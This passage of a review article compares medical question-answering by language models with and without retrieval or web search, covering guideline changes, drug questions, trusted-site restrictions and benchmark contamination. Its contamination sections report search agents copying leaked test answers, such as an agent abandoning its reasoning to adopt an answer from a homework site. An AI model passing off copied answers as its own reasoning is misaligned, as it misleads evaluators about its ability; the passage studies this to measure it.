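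In contrast, *IRB* (2026) found that models that already had the right information mostly stuck to it when retrieval went wrong, and that reasoning models made fewer errors than others in that situation. The two findings may be compatible. When a retriever only misses the relevant pages, the text it returns contains no rival answer, so it is easier to disregard than five pages making the same false claim. How often each happens in live medical searches matters a great deal, but these experiments can't settle it because they use a preset mix of good and bad text.

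### The repair, and the results for nine models

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the two weak stages. To improve retrieval, they searched with the model's own closed-book answer, including its reasoning, instead of the original question. To remove irrelevant passages, they trained a filter on the 3,200 passages that the students had labelled. The filter checks the top 256 results and passes at most 32 to the model. If it rejects them all, the model answers without any retrieved passages.

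The repair was tested on 2,374 questions from five sets (MedQA, MedMCQA, MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and MedXpertQA), which had not been used to design it.

| Model | Closed-book | Change with conventional RAG | Change with repaired RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
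| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 |

Conventional RAG lowered the scores of six of the nine models. The repair beat conventional RAG for all nine, but the two best models still did no better than without documents. GPT-5.4 lost 2.6 points under conventional RAG, almost certainly not by chance. With the repair it still lost 1.0 point, which could be chance (95% interval −2.3 to +0.3).

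The losses were larger on 1,278 JAMA Clinical Challenge cases, where conventional RAG cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%. Retrieval must therefore have turned at least 5.9% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones, and more if it also corrected some wrong answers. With the repaired pipeline, GPT-5.4 still scored 1.0 point below its closed-book accuracy, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.0 points.

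Strong models need not handle documents badly to produce the results in the table. Fitting the rescue and harm formula to the nine conventional-RAG results gives a rescue rate of about 10.5% and a harm rate of about 5%. Applying these two rates to every model reproduces all nine results to within 1.4 points. On this fit, retrieval starts to hurt at a closed-book accuracy of about 68%. The weakest model gained largely because it had many wrong answers to fix, and the strongest lost largely because it had many right answers to lose. The JAMA results fit about as well with a rescue rate near 9% and a harm rate near 7%. Fitting two rates to nine results can't prove that the rates were the same for every model, but that is the simpler explanation.

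A similar pattern appears within a single model. Conventional RAG raised Llama-3.1-70B's scores on MedXpertQA and MedMCQA, where the model started at 21.4% and 67.8%. It lowered the model's scores on MedQA, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where the model started at 77% or higher. Each set has 500 questions or fewer, so most of these changes are small enough to be noise, and their direction means more than their size.

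The repair is only partial. In JAMA cases that medical annotators checked in detail, 36.3% of the passages cited under the repaired pipeline were still irrelevant. The top eight passages contained nothing useful in 6 of 27 cases, compared with 5 of 27 before the repair. This is to be expected when the model's own reasoning is used as the query, because a wrong initial guess leads to a search for the wrong condition, as in the ehrlichiosis case, while a right one improves the search.

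### Do strong models already know what the collection holds?

Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what common medical collections contain and what public tests ask. If so, retrieved passages add little, and irrelevant ones can still mislead the model. Yeginbergen and colleagues hypothesized something similar after their largest models did well on English questions without any documents.

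If the explanation is right, a strong model should gain a lot from a collection that contains information it lacks. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a test with 639 questions based on published case reports of rare situations that standard guidelines don't cover. The questions changed details such as the patient's age and other illnesses, and physicians checked them. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly closed-book and about 82% with up to five case reports retrieved from a collection of 53,617. Retrieval must therefore have rescued at least 59% of its misses, several times the rescue rate implied by the Yale results.

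This supports the explanation, but the test favors retrieval. The collection contains the report each question came from, so a good search could find something close to the answer. A doctor with a new patient would find similar cases at best. GPT-5.2 also drafted the questions and graded the answers, although physicians agreed with 93% of a sample of its grades. The models still made a significant number of errors when Lee and colleagues gave them the source report. More than 40% of the errors by GPT-5.2 and three other leading models came from doing a different task from the one asked, for example by adding later treatment steps when the question asked for the next one.

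Ren's results for the Zanzibar assistant also fit this explanation. Adding guideline passages lowered the score on HealthBench questions by 0.01 for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion. The larger model scored roughly 0.26 without passages, so it lost more than a third of its score. When Ren gave the small model a much better retriever, the share of relevant passages rose from 27% to 40%, but the share of key facts in the answers barely changed (12.5% and 12.6%). With the prompt Ren chose for the final system, the assistant covered 32.8% of key facts without retrieval and 27.9% with it. A language model graded the answers, so the exact figures are less reliable than the ordering.

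Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that retrieval also lowered the accuracy of small models, which seems to conflict with the idea that only strong models lose accuracy. All three of their models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse on multiple-choice questions with retrieval, whichever of four collections they used. Mistral-7B fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%. But the scores without retrieval are hard to believe. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.8% on MedQA and 80.8% on MedMCQA, compared with 67.2% and 52.8% in the Yale tests. If the high scores are real, the break-even formula predicts losses for these small models as well. If something in the set-up inflated them, the losses may be an artefact too. Either way, the study is weak evidence against the explanation.

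The pattern may also arise because models have memorised some test questions, which raises their closed-book scores. *From Small to Large* gives some reason to doubt that memorisation explains most of the pattern. Each of the twelve models in that study failed to reconstruct between 73.2% and 90.7% of the questions, and scored about as well on those as overall. Kim and colleagues also looked for memorised questions, and removing the few they found made little difference. Both checks can miss questions that a model learned in training but cannot recite.

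The Yale team had one set of cases that could not have been in any model's training data, 2,019 dermatology consultations from two hospitals. With the repaired pipeline, Llama-3.1-8B's first-choice diagnosis matched the record 10.5 percentage points more often than without retrieval, and Llama-3.1-70B's matched 5.3 points more often. The records could not leave the hospital system, so the team did not test GPT-5.4 or GPT-4o on them. The effect of retrieval on a strong model's accuracy on private patient records remains unmeasured.

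### Live search

The Yale study has a larger limitation because its pipeline searched a fixed collection once for every question. It could not open a web page, follow up a bad result with a better query, or skip the search. A model with a live search tool can do all of these, so GPT-5.4's losses do not show how it would perform with web search.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested live search on a different task, estimating population figures such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their life. In a preliminary experiment, four models had access to their providers' own search tools, with up to five searches per question. Search made the estimates worse overall, giving the better estimate in only 39.8% of matched comparisons (p = 0.009). Its worst result was on figures from NHANES, a large American health survey, where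 it gave the better estimate in 25% of comparisons. The share was 47% on country-level figures for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure.

Accuracy fell most in the models that were already accurate without search. Search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. The median error of GPT-5.2, the least accurate of the four without search, fell from 5.5 to 2.6, though with 32 matched questions that could be chance. Hobor and colleagues conclude that search may interfere with answers a model already gets right.

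It seems at least as likely that the searches returned similar but wrong figures. The researchers computed their figures from raw survey data, so few web pages would state them exactly. A search for the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lifetime will probably turn up the share who smoke now, which is much lower. Part of the contrast between models may also be due to chance, because a model that happened to do well in the run without search would tend to do worse in any second run. The experiment used 25 questions from each of four sources, so it is more useful as a warning about similar but wrong figures than as a measurement of how search affects clinical answers.

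In other tests, live search raised the accuracy of strong models. Tongyi Deep Research started at 89% on MedQA and gained 2.3 points, so its rescue rate was more than eight times its harm rate, though leaked answers may have helped. Web text raised Llama-3.1-70B's MedQA score by 3.3 points in the Yeginbergen study, while the fixed collection lowered the same model's score by 2.4 points in the Yale study. The two studies used different prompts, queries and numbers of documents, so this doesn't prove that the web is the better source, but it shows that retrieval doesn't always lower the accuracy of a model that strong.

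Search can also make models answer questions they should decline. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on general questions, half of which had no proper answer because they were ambiguous, rested on a false premise or asked about something unknown. Most of these tests used a search tool over Wikipedia. Search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it made the models less likely to abstain when they should. Much of that decline came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate of correct abstention fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell modestly, from 52.7% to 50.2%. Even a modest decline would matter in medicine, where a patient's question often leaves out the detail that decides the answer. Medical exams can't detect this problem because almost all their questions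 have an answer.

### Searching only when it helps

One remedy is to retrieve only when the model needs it. *When Retrieval Helps* (2026) tested this on mental-health questions written to provoke unsafe answers. Retrieving for every question made failures more common, mainly inappropriate therapy advice and unfounded assumptions about the person asking. A selective version retrieved for 7.5% of the questions. It failed no more often than the closed-book model, but its answers were no better either.

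The retriever's score is a poor guide to when a model should retrieve. Ren tested whether the similarity score between a question and its passages could separate the questions that retrieval helped from those it hurt. For one small model on 300 questions, the score did no better than chance. A perfect rule for deciding when to retrieve would have raised the share of key facts in that model's answers from 29.7% to 35.4%. Ren concludes that a useful signal would have to come from the model, for example from whether it gives the same answer when asked several times.

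## Does search help with recent guidelines and open-ended clinical questions?

Exam questions mostly test settled medicine, where retrieval most often lowers a strong model's score. People usually search for something else, such as what a guideline now recommends, whether a drug is safe for a particular patient, or what a trial found. Models tend to know less about these, so search can help more if it finds the right page and the model applies it properly.

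### Answering from a guideline

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, wrote 50 questions from the German national guideline on cancer of the oral cavity. Five models answered every question both with and without help from the guideline. For the answers with help, a retriever picked the five most relevant passages and added them to the model's input. Claude Sonnet 5, whose developer had no model in the test, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer, without being told whether the model had seen guideline passages. It also flagged answers that contained a false or invented claim.

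| Model | Score without guideline | Score with guideline | Gain | Answers with a false claim | Gain on 25 extra questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | +0.94 | 36% → 4% | +1.24 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | +0.86 | 64% → 4% | +1.20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.62 | 4.34 | +0.72 | 58% → 6% | +1.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | +0.36 | 26% → 2% | +1.24 |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | +0.30 | 28% → 4% | +0.64 |

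On the original 50 questions, the gains from search for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 could be due to chance. On 25 extra questions from the same guideline, every model improved clearly, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained as much as the weaker models. So the finding that strong models barely benefit from search depends partly on the choice of questions.

Retrieval worked much better here than in the Yale pipeline, whose passages contained only 41% of the facts that a good answer needed. The German retriever put the right section among its five passages for 92% of the questions. It searched only one 156-page document, which was certain to contain the answer. The questions also suited retrieval, since 39 of the 50 asked for a specific statement in the guideline or the strength of a recommendation, while the other 11 asked for a clinical decision or described a patient.

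The human ratings in this study are hard to trust. Three surgeons rated the answers after the team had removed all citations to hide which answers had used the guideline, but the surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. They also rated a version of GPT-5 with the guideline attached at 4.78, after rating it at 3.80 in an earlier round. Vollmer and colleagues therefore put more weight on the automated judge, though they concede that it could share the surgeons' preferences because they had checked it against the surgeons' ratings.

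The study's most striking result is the fall in false claims from 42% to 4% on average, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain. In the earlier round, the surgeons found invented content in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers, while the judge found it in 36%. Retrieval also shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264, which left less room for mistakes. The fall remained large after adjusting for length and appeared in all five models, so retrieval does seem to reduce false claims.

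### Questions whose answers postdate training

The German guideline dates from March 2021, before any of the five models finished training, so its text was probably available to their developers. The gains therefore came from search supplying details the models had not learned or could not recall. That is useful, but it does not show that search keeps an ageing model up to date.

A better test sorts questions by whether the answer became public before or after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. The model then answers both groups with and without search. Suppose the results look like this:

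| Answer became public | Closed-book | With search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 80% | 83% | 3 |
| After the cutoff | 50% | 81% | 31 |

On an older question, a closed-book error may come from faulty reasoning or poor recall, and search may fix it only by reminding the model of something it half knew. A model can't have stored an answer that did not exist when its training ended. Any correct closed-book answer in the second row must come from inference or luck, and most of the 31-point gain must be information that the model lacked. The gain on older questions estimates the other ways in which search helps, so subtracting it isolates the new information:

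$$(81 - 50) - (83 - 80) = 28 \text{ points}$$

The scores with search are almost the same in both rows, which suggests that the newer questions were no harder. But the split can't distinguish a new guideline from a leaked copy of the test's answers, because both would be new to the model.

The closed-book column is not enough by itself. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge across occupations, 14 of 15 models showed no drop on questions from after their cutoff. GPT-5.2 scored 51.0% on questions from before its cutoff and 72.6% on later ones. The newer questions may have been easier, or general expertise may have been enough to answer them. The set of post-cutoff questions can also be very small. For GPT-5.4, it contained three.

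A model's training cutoff is also only a rough guide to what it has seen. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) tested whether models could pick out drug targets that went on to clinical trials. Without retrieval, they performed practically the same on trials that started before and after the cutoff. The paper says a real drop might not show up because developers give only approximate cutoff dates and companies announce some trials before they start. Newly approved drugs pose the same problem. Trial results and company announcements usually come well before approval, so a model may know a lot about a drug approved after its training ended.

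*BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical studies, shows how carefully papers need to be dated. It uses only papers that first became public after June 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff among the models it tests. Dating each paper by its earliest appearance excluded 95 candidates that had earlier preprints. The benchmark does not rely on telling models to ignore what they learned after a certain date, because earlier research found that they use that knowledge anyway.

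It also matters which date researchers use. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) splits diagnostic cases from the New England Journal of Medicine by publication date, which is a good way to check for memorised cases. But a newly published case may involve a disease that doctors have recognised for a century, so a model could solve it entirely from stored knowledge.

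The full design, with both groups of questions and several levels of search, has been used for scientific forecasting. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether, how and when certain scientific advances would happen. For 500 of these advances, they compared no search, search limited to material from before the cutoff, and unrestricted search. For advances that came before the cutoff, the older material produced most of the improvement on most tasks. So models gained a good deal from information that was available when they were trained, which is why the subtraction above is needed. Medicine seems to have no published equivalent, and there seems to be no such test at all for newly approved drugs.

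### When a guideline changes

The closest medical evidence comes from Guan and colleagues, who wrote 721 questions on guideline changes. They gave models ready-made tools for searching over several turns and saw only limited improvement. Old advice is also hard for a reader to spot. *Facts Fade Fast* reviewed a large number of wrong answers and found that models often cited real reviews that were many years old. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same danger in cancer care, where a model can support a superseded treatment with evidence that was valid when doctors still used it.

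After finding a new recommendation, a model must also use it correctly. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes between successive editions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the new edition, roughly what a successful search might return. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included everything that had changed.

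| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

The last column is a strict standard, because an answer can leave out part of a revision and still be safe. Two clinicians checked 300 answers from Qwen3-4B and found that 144 did not include the whole change, but they judged 61 of those clinically incorrect. The middle column is therefore the better guide to harm. Even GPT-5.6 Sol gave a clinically incorrect answer 8.4% of the time when given the new evidence, so better search could not have prevented those errors.

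Most of the failures were omissions. Qwen3-4B kept outdated advice in only 5.9% of its answers. More often, it dropped a condition or got the strength of the recommendation wrong. In the invented case of the woman with diabetes, dropping a condition would mean recommending drug B without saying that it comes first only below a certain level of kidney function. Telling the model to put the new evidence first cut the share of answers with outdated advice to 4.3%, but the share that included the whole change rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%.

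GPT-5 extracted the changes, verified them and graded the answers, so its mistakes could affect every stage of the study. The gap between recognising a change and including all of it was almost the same with a second grader, GPT-5.6 Sol (for Qwen3-4B, 31.4 points against 32.3).

### Questions about drugs

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) compared AMIE, Google's medical dialogue system, with primary care physicians on 600 questions about medicines. Both answered first without references and then with them. AMIE had to find the relevant entries in American and British drug databases, while the physicians received the right drug labels.

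| Questions | AMIE, closed-book and with references | Physicians, closed-book and with references |
|---|---|---|
| 282 easier questions | 52.8% → 73.8% (+21.0) | 46.5% → 67.4% (+20.9) |
| 318 harder questions | 50.6% → 57.9% (+7.3) | 41.5% → 47.8% (+6.3) |

AMIE and the physicians gained almost the same amount. Errors on the easier questions came mostly from missing information. On the harder ones, physicians who had the correct label still got more than half wrong, so the difficulty must lie largely in working out what the label implies for the question.

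A general web search may not find drug information as complete as that in AMIE's databases, which are built to record it. In *CLADE* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly identified a disease that a drug treats in 84.2% of cases where the drug's Wikipedia page named the disease, but in only 44.0% of cases where it did not. Returning that page would therefore help least in the cases where the model is most often wrong.

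Safety information is even harder to find in ordinary text. *LABEL* (2026) checked how often Wikipedia and PubMed text mentioned the uses and contraindications (conditions in which a patient should not take a drug) of 574 drugs. Wikipedia mentioned 20.3% of the uses and 9.8% of the contraindications, while PubMed mentioned 26.3% and 11.4%. A search limited to general sources would therefore miss most of both, and would be about twice as likely to find a given use as a given contraindication.

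### Questions from patients

Patients rarely ask for a single fact. The questions in *PanCanBench* came from the help line of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, an American charity. They include whether a relative should stop treatment and whether a vegan diet slows the cancer. Cancer doctors in training wrote 3,130 grading criteria for 282 such questions. An answer to a question about high-dose vitamin C with chemotherapy can earn 44 points, including ten for noting that the main American cancer guidelines do not recommend it, ten for advising the patient to consult an oncologist, and five for giving identifiable citations for the studies it mentions.

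The test of web search used the 40 questions whose criteria asked for references, which should have favoured search. Scores still fell slightly with search, from 73.8% to 72.8% for GPT-5 and from 66.8% to 63.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither fall is statistically significant (p = 0.65 and 0.25), and with so few questions the test could also have missed a real gain of a few points. GPT-5 graded all the answers, including its own. Its agreement with the doctors was only moderate, about the same as their agreement with each other.

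The models searched on more than 80% of these questions, but after searching they sometimes left out correct information that they had included without search. On one question about clinical trials, a model explained the trial phases without search but did not mention them with search. Similarly, in the Yale study, models covered fewer of the necessary facts after receiving passages that lacked them. Grading criteria of this kind penalise omissions heavily, so a shorter answer based on a few web pages can lose points even when everything in it is true.

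When a criterion required a reference, GPT-5 supplied an appropriate one 83.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed this in 56.0% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 52.5%. Although 95.8% of Claude's links supported what it had written, they often led to general health sites when the criteria required peer-reviewed research.

### Facts that take several searches to find

Some tests make the search difficult. Chen, Moreira and colleagues (2025) built *MedBrowseComp* from 121 cancer trials listed on HemOnc.org, a reference site that oncologists maintain. They linked each trial to its publication, its drugs' approval and patent records, and the share prices of the companies involved. They then turned each trial into five questions that take one to five steps to answer.

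One of the longer questions starts from a trial's registration number. The agent has to find the more effective treatment in the trial, identify its ingredient beginning with E, find the company that most recently won approval for that ingredient, and report the company's opening share price on the day of approval.

| Steps needed | Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, closed-book | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search |
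|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 8.3% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 121 | 3.3% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 121 | 7.4% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 39 | 0% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 51 | 0% | 0% |

The table omits 152 questions whose correct answer is "not applicable", which distort the scores a good deal. With them included, GPT-4.1 scored 49.6% on the four-step questions without search, but all of its correct answers were "not applicable".

The one-step row is among the clearest evidence that search can supply obscure facts. Search led to correct answers on at least 74% of the questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong closed-book. Scores on questions with more steps fall faster than an accumulation of small errors would explain. If every step succeeded 76% of the time, the score on two-step questions would be about 58%, not 10.7%. The later steps must be harder, perhaps because they often depend on details in long tables of patent data.

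Agents that search over many turns did better on a subset of 50 questions, ten at each length. OpenAI's o3 scored 19 with ordinary search and 25.5 as a deep research agent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 14 to 24.5. *MedResearcher-R1* (2025) later reported 27.5 for a 32-billion-parameter agent trained specifically for medical search. Its lead over o3 is two questions, which could easily be chance.

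These scores measure how well an agent can look up a series of facts when the question specifies which facts to find and in what order. Much of clinical judgement consists of working that out, for example by realising that kidney function determines which diabetes drug to choose. Doctors also seldom need a share price or a patent's expiry date, although Chen and colleagues describe the questions as mirroring clinical situations. The typical failures have little to do with medicine either. One agent used up its tool calls confirming details of the trial and had none left to look up the share price. Another relied on press releases instead of the Orange Book, the official American register of drug approvals and patents.

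Other developers have made similar objections. Wang and colleagues, who built DeepMed, point out that MedBrowseComp does not target diagnosis or clinical decisions. Lin and colleagues criticise tests of this kind for relying on a few fixed websites, unlike a real search for medical information. An agent could do well on MedBrowseComp and still misjudge a patient. A poor score is more informative than a good one, since an agent that can't find a trial's publication is unlikely to find the right guideline either.

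### Searching only trusted sites

If poor sources are part of the problem, one remedy is to block them. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 130 questions based on the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology. Half asked for facts and half described a patient. Three versions of Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, answered each question four times using the open web and four times with search limited to the academy's website and its journals. OpenEvidence, a service for health professionals that searches medical literature, answered the same questions. Neurologists rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had written it.

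| System | Correct, open web | Correct, permitted sites only | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% | 17.7 |
| Perplexity Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% | 7.9 |
| Perplexity Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% | 7.8 |
| OpenEvidence | – | 82.5% (its own index) | – |

For Sonar, the weakest version, the restriction also cut the share of answers rated wrong by about a third, from 11.7%. The two stronger versions gave about as many wrong answers as before, so their gains came from partly correct answers becoming correct. All three versions did better on factual questions than on patient cases, with or without the restriction.

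Masanneck and colleagues also compared ratings by the sources each answer cited. Sonar's odds of a higher rating were half as large when it cited at least one news site, blog or general health page, and about twice as large when it cited the academy or its journals. Question difficulty might explain some of this, since an obscure question may both be hard to answer and turn up poor sources. For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro the type of source made no detectable difference, yet limiting its search still added 7.8 points. The restriction may therefore help strong models more by leading them to the exact guideline than by keeping unreliable pages away.

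Every version of Perplexity searched in every condition, so the study can't show whether search improved on any model's stored knowledge. For about a third of the questions, Sonar's four open-web runs did not all receive the same rating, so a single run per question is an unreliable way to judge a weak system.

The study could not show the main drawback of a restricted search, because its questions came from the academy's guidelines and the two permitted sites were bound to contain the answers. In a clinic, someone has to choose the sites before knowing the question. A list suited to neurology would work badly for the woman with diabetes, and even a neurologist might miss a drug safety warning that a regulator had published elsewhere. A list limited to one professional body would also leave out any disagreement from the others.

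Chen and colleagues tested how much a trusted site helps on MedBrowseComp's simpler tasks. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet operate a web browser, starting either with no particular site or from the HemOnc.org homepage. Starting from HemOnc.org raised its success at finding the PubMed ID of a trial's publication from 11.6% to 43.0%. Its success at finding the trial's start date hardly changed (30.6% to 31.4%), because the official date was on a different site, the American trials registry.

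Specialised databases can widen coverage without opening the search to everything. The *MedResearcher-R1* agent has a tool that searches American drug records, trial registries and PubMed alongside the ordinary web. Without it, the agent's MedBrowseComp score fell from 27.5 to 23.1 out of 50. But its score on a general, non-medical search test, which better medical sources should not affect, fell even more, from 54 to 40. Removing the tool may have weakened the agent in some other way, so source quality may not explain all of the loss on MedBrowseComp.

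## How much of the gain comes from finding the test answers online?

A search agent can get an exam question right without finding any medical evidence, because many exam questions are on the web with their answers. On one MedQA question, Tongyi Deep Research abandoned its reasoning partway through and adopted the answer it found on Chegg, a homework-help site. The question counts towards the gain from search, although the same search would not help with a patient whose case has never appeared in an exam.

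Search-time contamination occurs when a model finds the test question, its source or its answer online during the test. It raises only the score with search, so the whole increase counts toward the measured gain. An older problem, test questions in the training text, raises a model's score whether or not it searches.

Wang and colleagues, whose six medical question sets supplied Tongyi's scores with and without search, sort these leaks into three grades. The mildest is a trace of the benchmark in the search results, such as a web address with "medqa" in it. The second is a page that contains the question's wording, or the article the question was based on, but no answer. The most serious is a page that gives both the question and its answer, which lets the agent answer without any medical reasoning.

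### The first measurements

Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, first measured the problem on general benchmarks. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They flagged a question if any retrieved web address contained both the benchmark's name and "huggingface". Hugging Face is the main site where AI researchers share datasets.

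All three agents came across such a copy on about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 2% and 4% on GPQA. In one log, an agent compared its own result with the answer in the dataset and submitted the dataset's answer.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research, the strongest of the three, scored about 20 points higher on flagged questions than on the rest. But the flagged questions may have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak added about half a point to the score on the whole exam (3.4% of 15). That is small next to the 5 to 13 points that tools add on this exam, though it could reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

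On GPQA, the agents scored no better on flagged questions than on the others. But Sonar Deep Research did worse on the flagged questions when the researchers reran it with Hugging Face blocked, which suggests that the copies had helped. The flagged questions were probably harder than average, which hid the benefit.

Han and colleagues also ran each full benchmark under four restrictions: no search, Hugging Face blocked, only Hugging Face allowed, and only pages dated before the benchmark's release. Without search, Sonar Deep Research scored about a third as high on Humanity's Last Exam as it did with unrestricted search, and less than half as high on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face lowered both scores only slightly, so most of the useful material was on other sites. The date limit also lowered both scores, though they stayed well above those with no search or with Hugging Face alone. Pages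 published after the release, such as copies and discussions of the questions, therefore seem to have helped somewhat. GPQA scores changed little under any restriction.

The researchers also tried search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that they almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The check covered only one website and relied only on web addresses, so it is weak reassurance for medicine, where exam questions circulate on many other sites.

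### Six medical question sets

Wang and colleagues built a detector for each grade of leak. For traces, a program compares the addresses in the search results with a list of patterns that covers dataset hosts, flashcard and exam-preparation sites such as Quizlet, and benchmark names. The list also includes bare words such as "test" and "question", so a page about a blood test might count as a trace.

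The program measures shared wording by finding the longest stretch of text that a page shares with the question and dividing its length by the question's length. To check for leaked answers, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads what the agent retrieved. It reports a leak only if the text repeats long passages of the question word for word along with the correct answer. A similar question about a patient of a different age does not count.

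People then checked the answer detector. On MedQA, 37 of the 39 leaks it reported were real, a precision of 95%. On the first 160 Medbullets questions, its precision was 100%, and it found 83% of the real leaks. The 83% is rough because the run contained so few leaks that the figure must be either 5 out of 6 or 10 out of 12.

| Question set | Questions | Any trace of the test | Wording found, no answer | Question found with its answer | Correct when the answer was found |
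|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 16 | 34 (2.7%) | 33 of 34 |
| MedMCQA, longer half | 2,089 | 74.5% | 115 | 507 (24.3%) | 481 of 507 |
| MMLU medical, longer half | 544 | 29.8% | 6 | 42 (7.7%) | 41 of 42 |
| MedXpertQA, text | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0 | 23 (0.9%) | 17 of 23 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 48.3% | 3 | 3 (2.0%) | 3 of 3 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 5 | 9 (3.0%) | 8 of 9 |

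MedMCQA accounts for 507 of the 618 questions on which Tongyi found the answer. The older sets leak more, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because websites have had longer to copy and discuss them. New tests can also leak, as questions from MedXpertQA did through a research article that quotes them.

Traces are a poor sign of contamination. Tongyi scored higher on questions with a trace than on questions without one in four of the sets, but lower in the other two. On MedQA, it correctly answered 88.0% of the questions with a trace and 92.8% of those without. Finding a question's wording without its answer didn't help either. The agent's accuracy was only 61.7% on the 115 MedMCQA questions where that happened.

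Finding a leaked answer quickly made the agent much more accurate. On MedMCQA, its working answer was correct 19% of the time on the turn when it found the leak and 79% of the time one turn later. On MedQA, the share rose from 8% to 90%. These jumps somewhat exaggerate the effect, because turns before the agent had stated an answer count as wrong. The agent sometimes needed another turn or two to answer correctly, since a website may list the options in a different order from the test.

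The best-known figure from the study is that contamination can inflate scores on Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. This matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 questions with no trace of the test (20.8%). But 4% is too high an estimate of the gain from leaked answers. The agent found only three answers, which added about 2 points at most, even if it would have missed all three questions without them.

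#### Sixty leaks and two points

Wang and colleagues also audited three commercial agents on the first 100 MedQA questions. These agents do not show their full search records, so the researchers matched each question against the pages the agent had visited and checked the matches by hand. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page containing the question and its answer for 60 questions, and Step Deep Research did so for 9. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search selected sources instead of the general web, did so for none.

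But search had raised Gemini's score only from 97% to 99%. Gemini would have answered nearly all of the 60 questions correctly anyway, so the leaks can explain at most three of its correct answers. How often an agent finds leaked answers is therefore a bad guide to how much they inflate its score, which also depends on how many of those questions it would otherwise have missed.

Gemini's 60% is also far above Tongyi's 2.7% on the full MedQA set. The two figures come from different detection methods, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that one agent's exposure is a poor predictor of another's.

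### An estimate for MedMCQA

If an agent finds the answer on a share $s$ of the questions and gets a fraction $p_1$ of those right, and if it would have got a fraction $p_0$ of them right without the leak, then leaked answers add

$$L = s\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

to its score. For Tongyi on MedMCQA, $s$ is 507/2,089, or 24.3%, and $p_1$ is 481/507, or 94.9%. The study does not give $p_0$, which has to come from some other group of questions. The choice matters a great deal, as the table shows for a total gain from search of 14.9 points.

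| Assumed accuracy on the 507 questions without the leak | Where the figure comes from | Points added by leaked answers | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.2% | Questions with no trace of the test, search on | 1.1 | 13.7 |
| 84.4% | Questions with a trace only, search on | 2.5 | 12.3 |
| 72.5% | All questions, search off | 5.4 | 9.4 |
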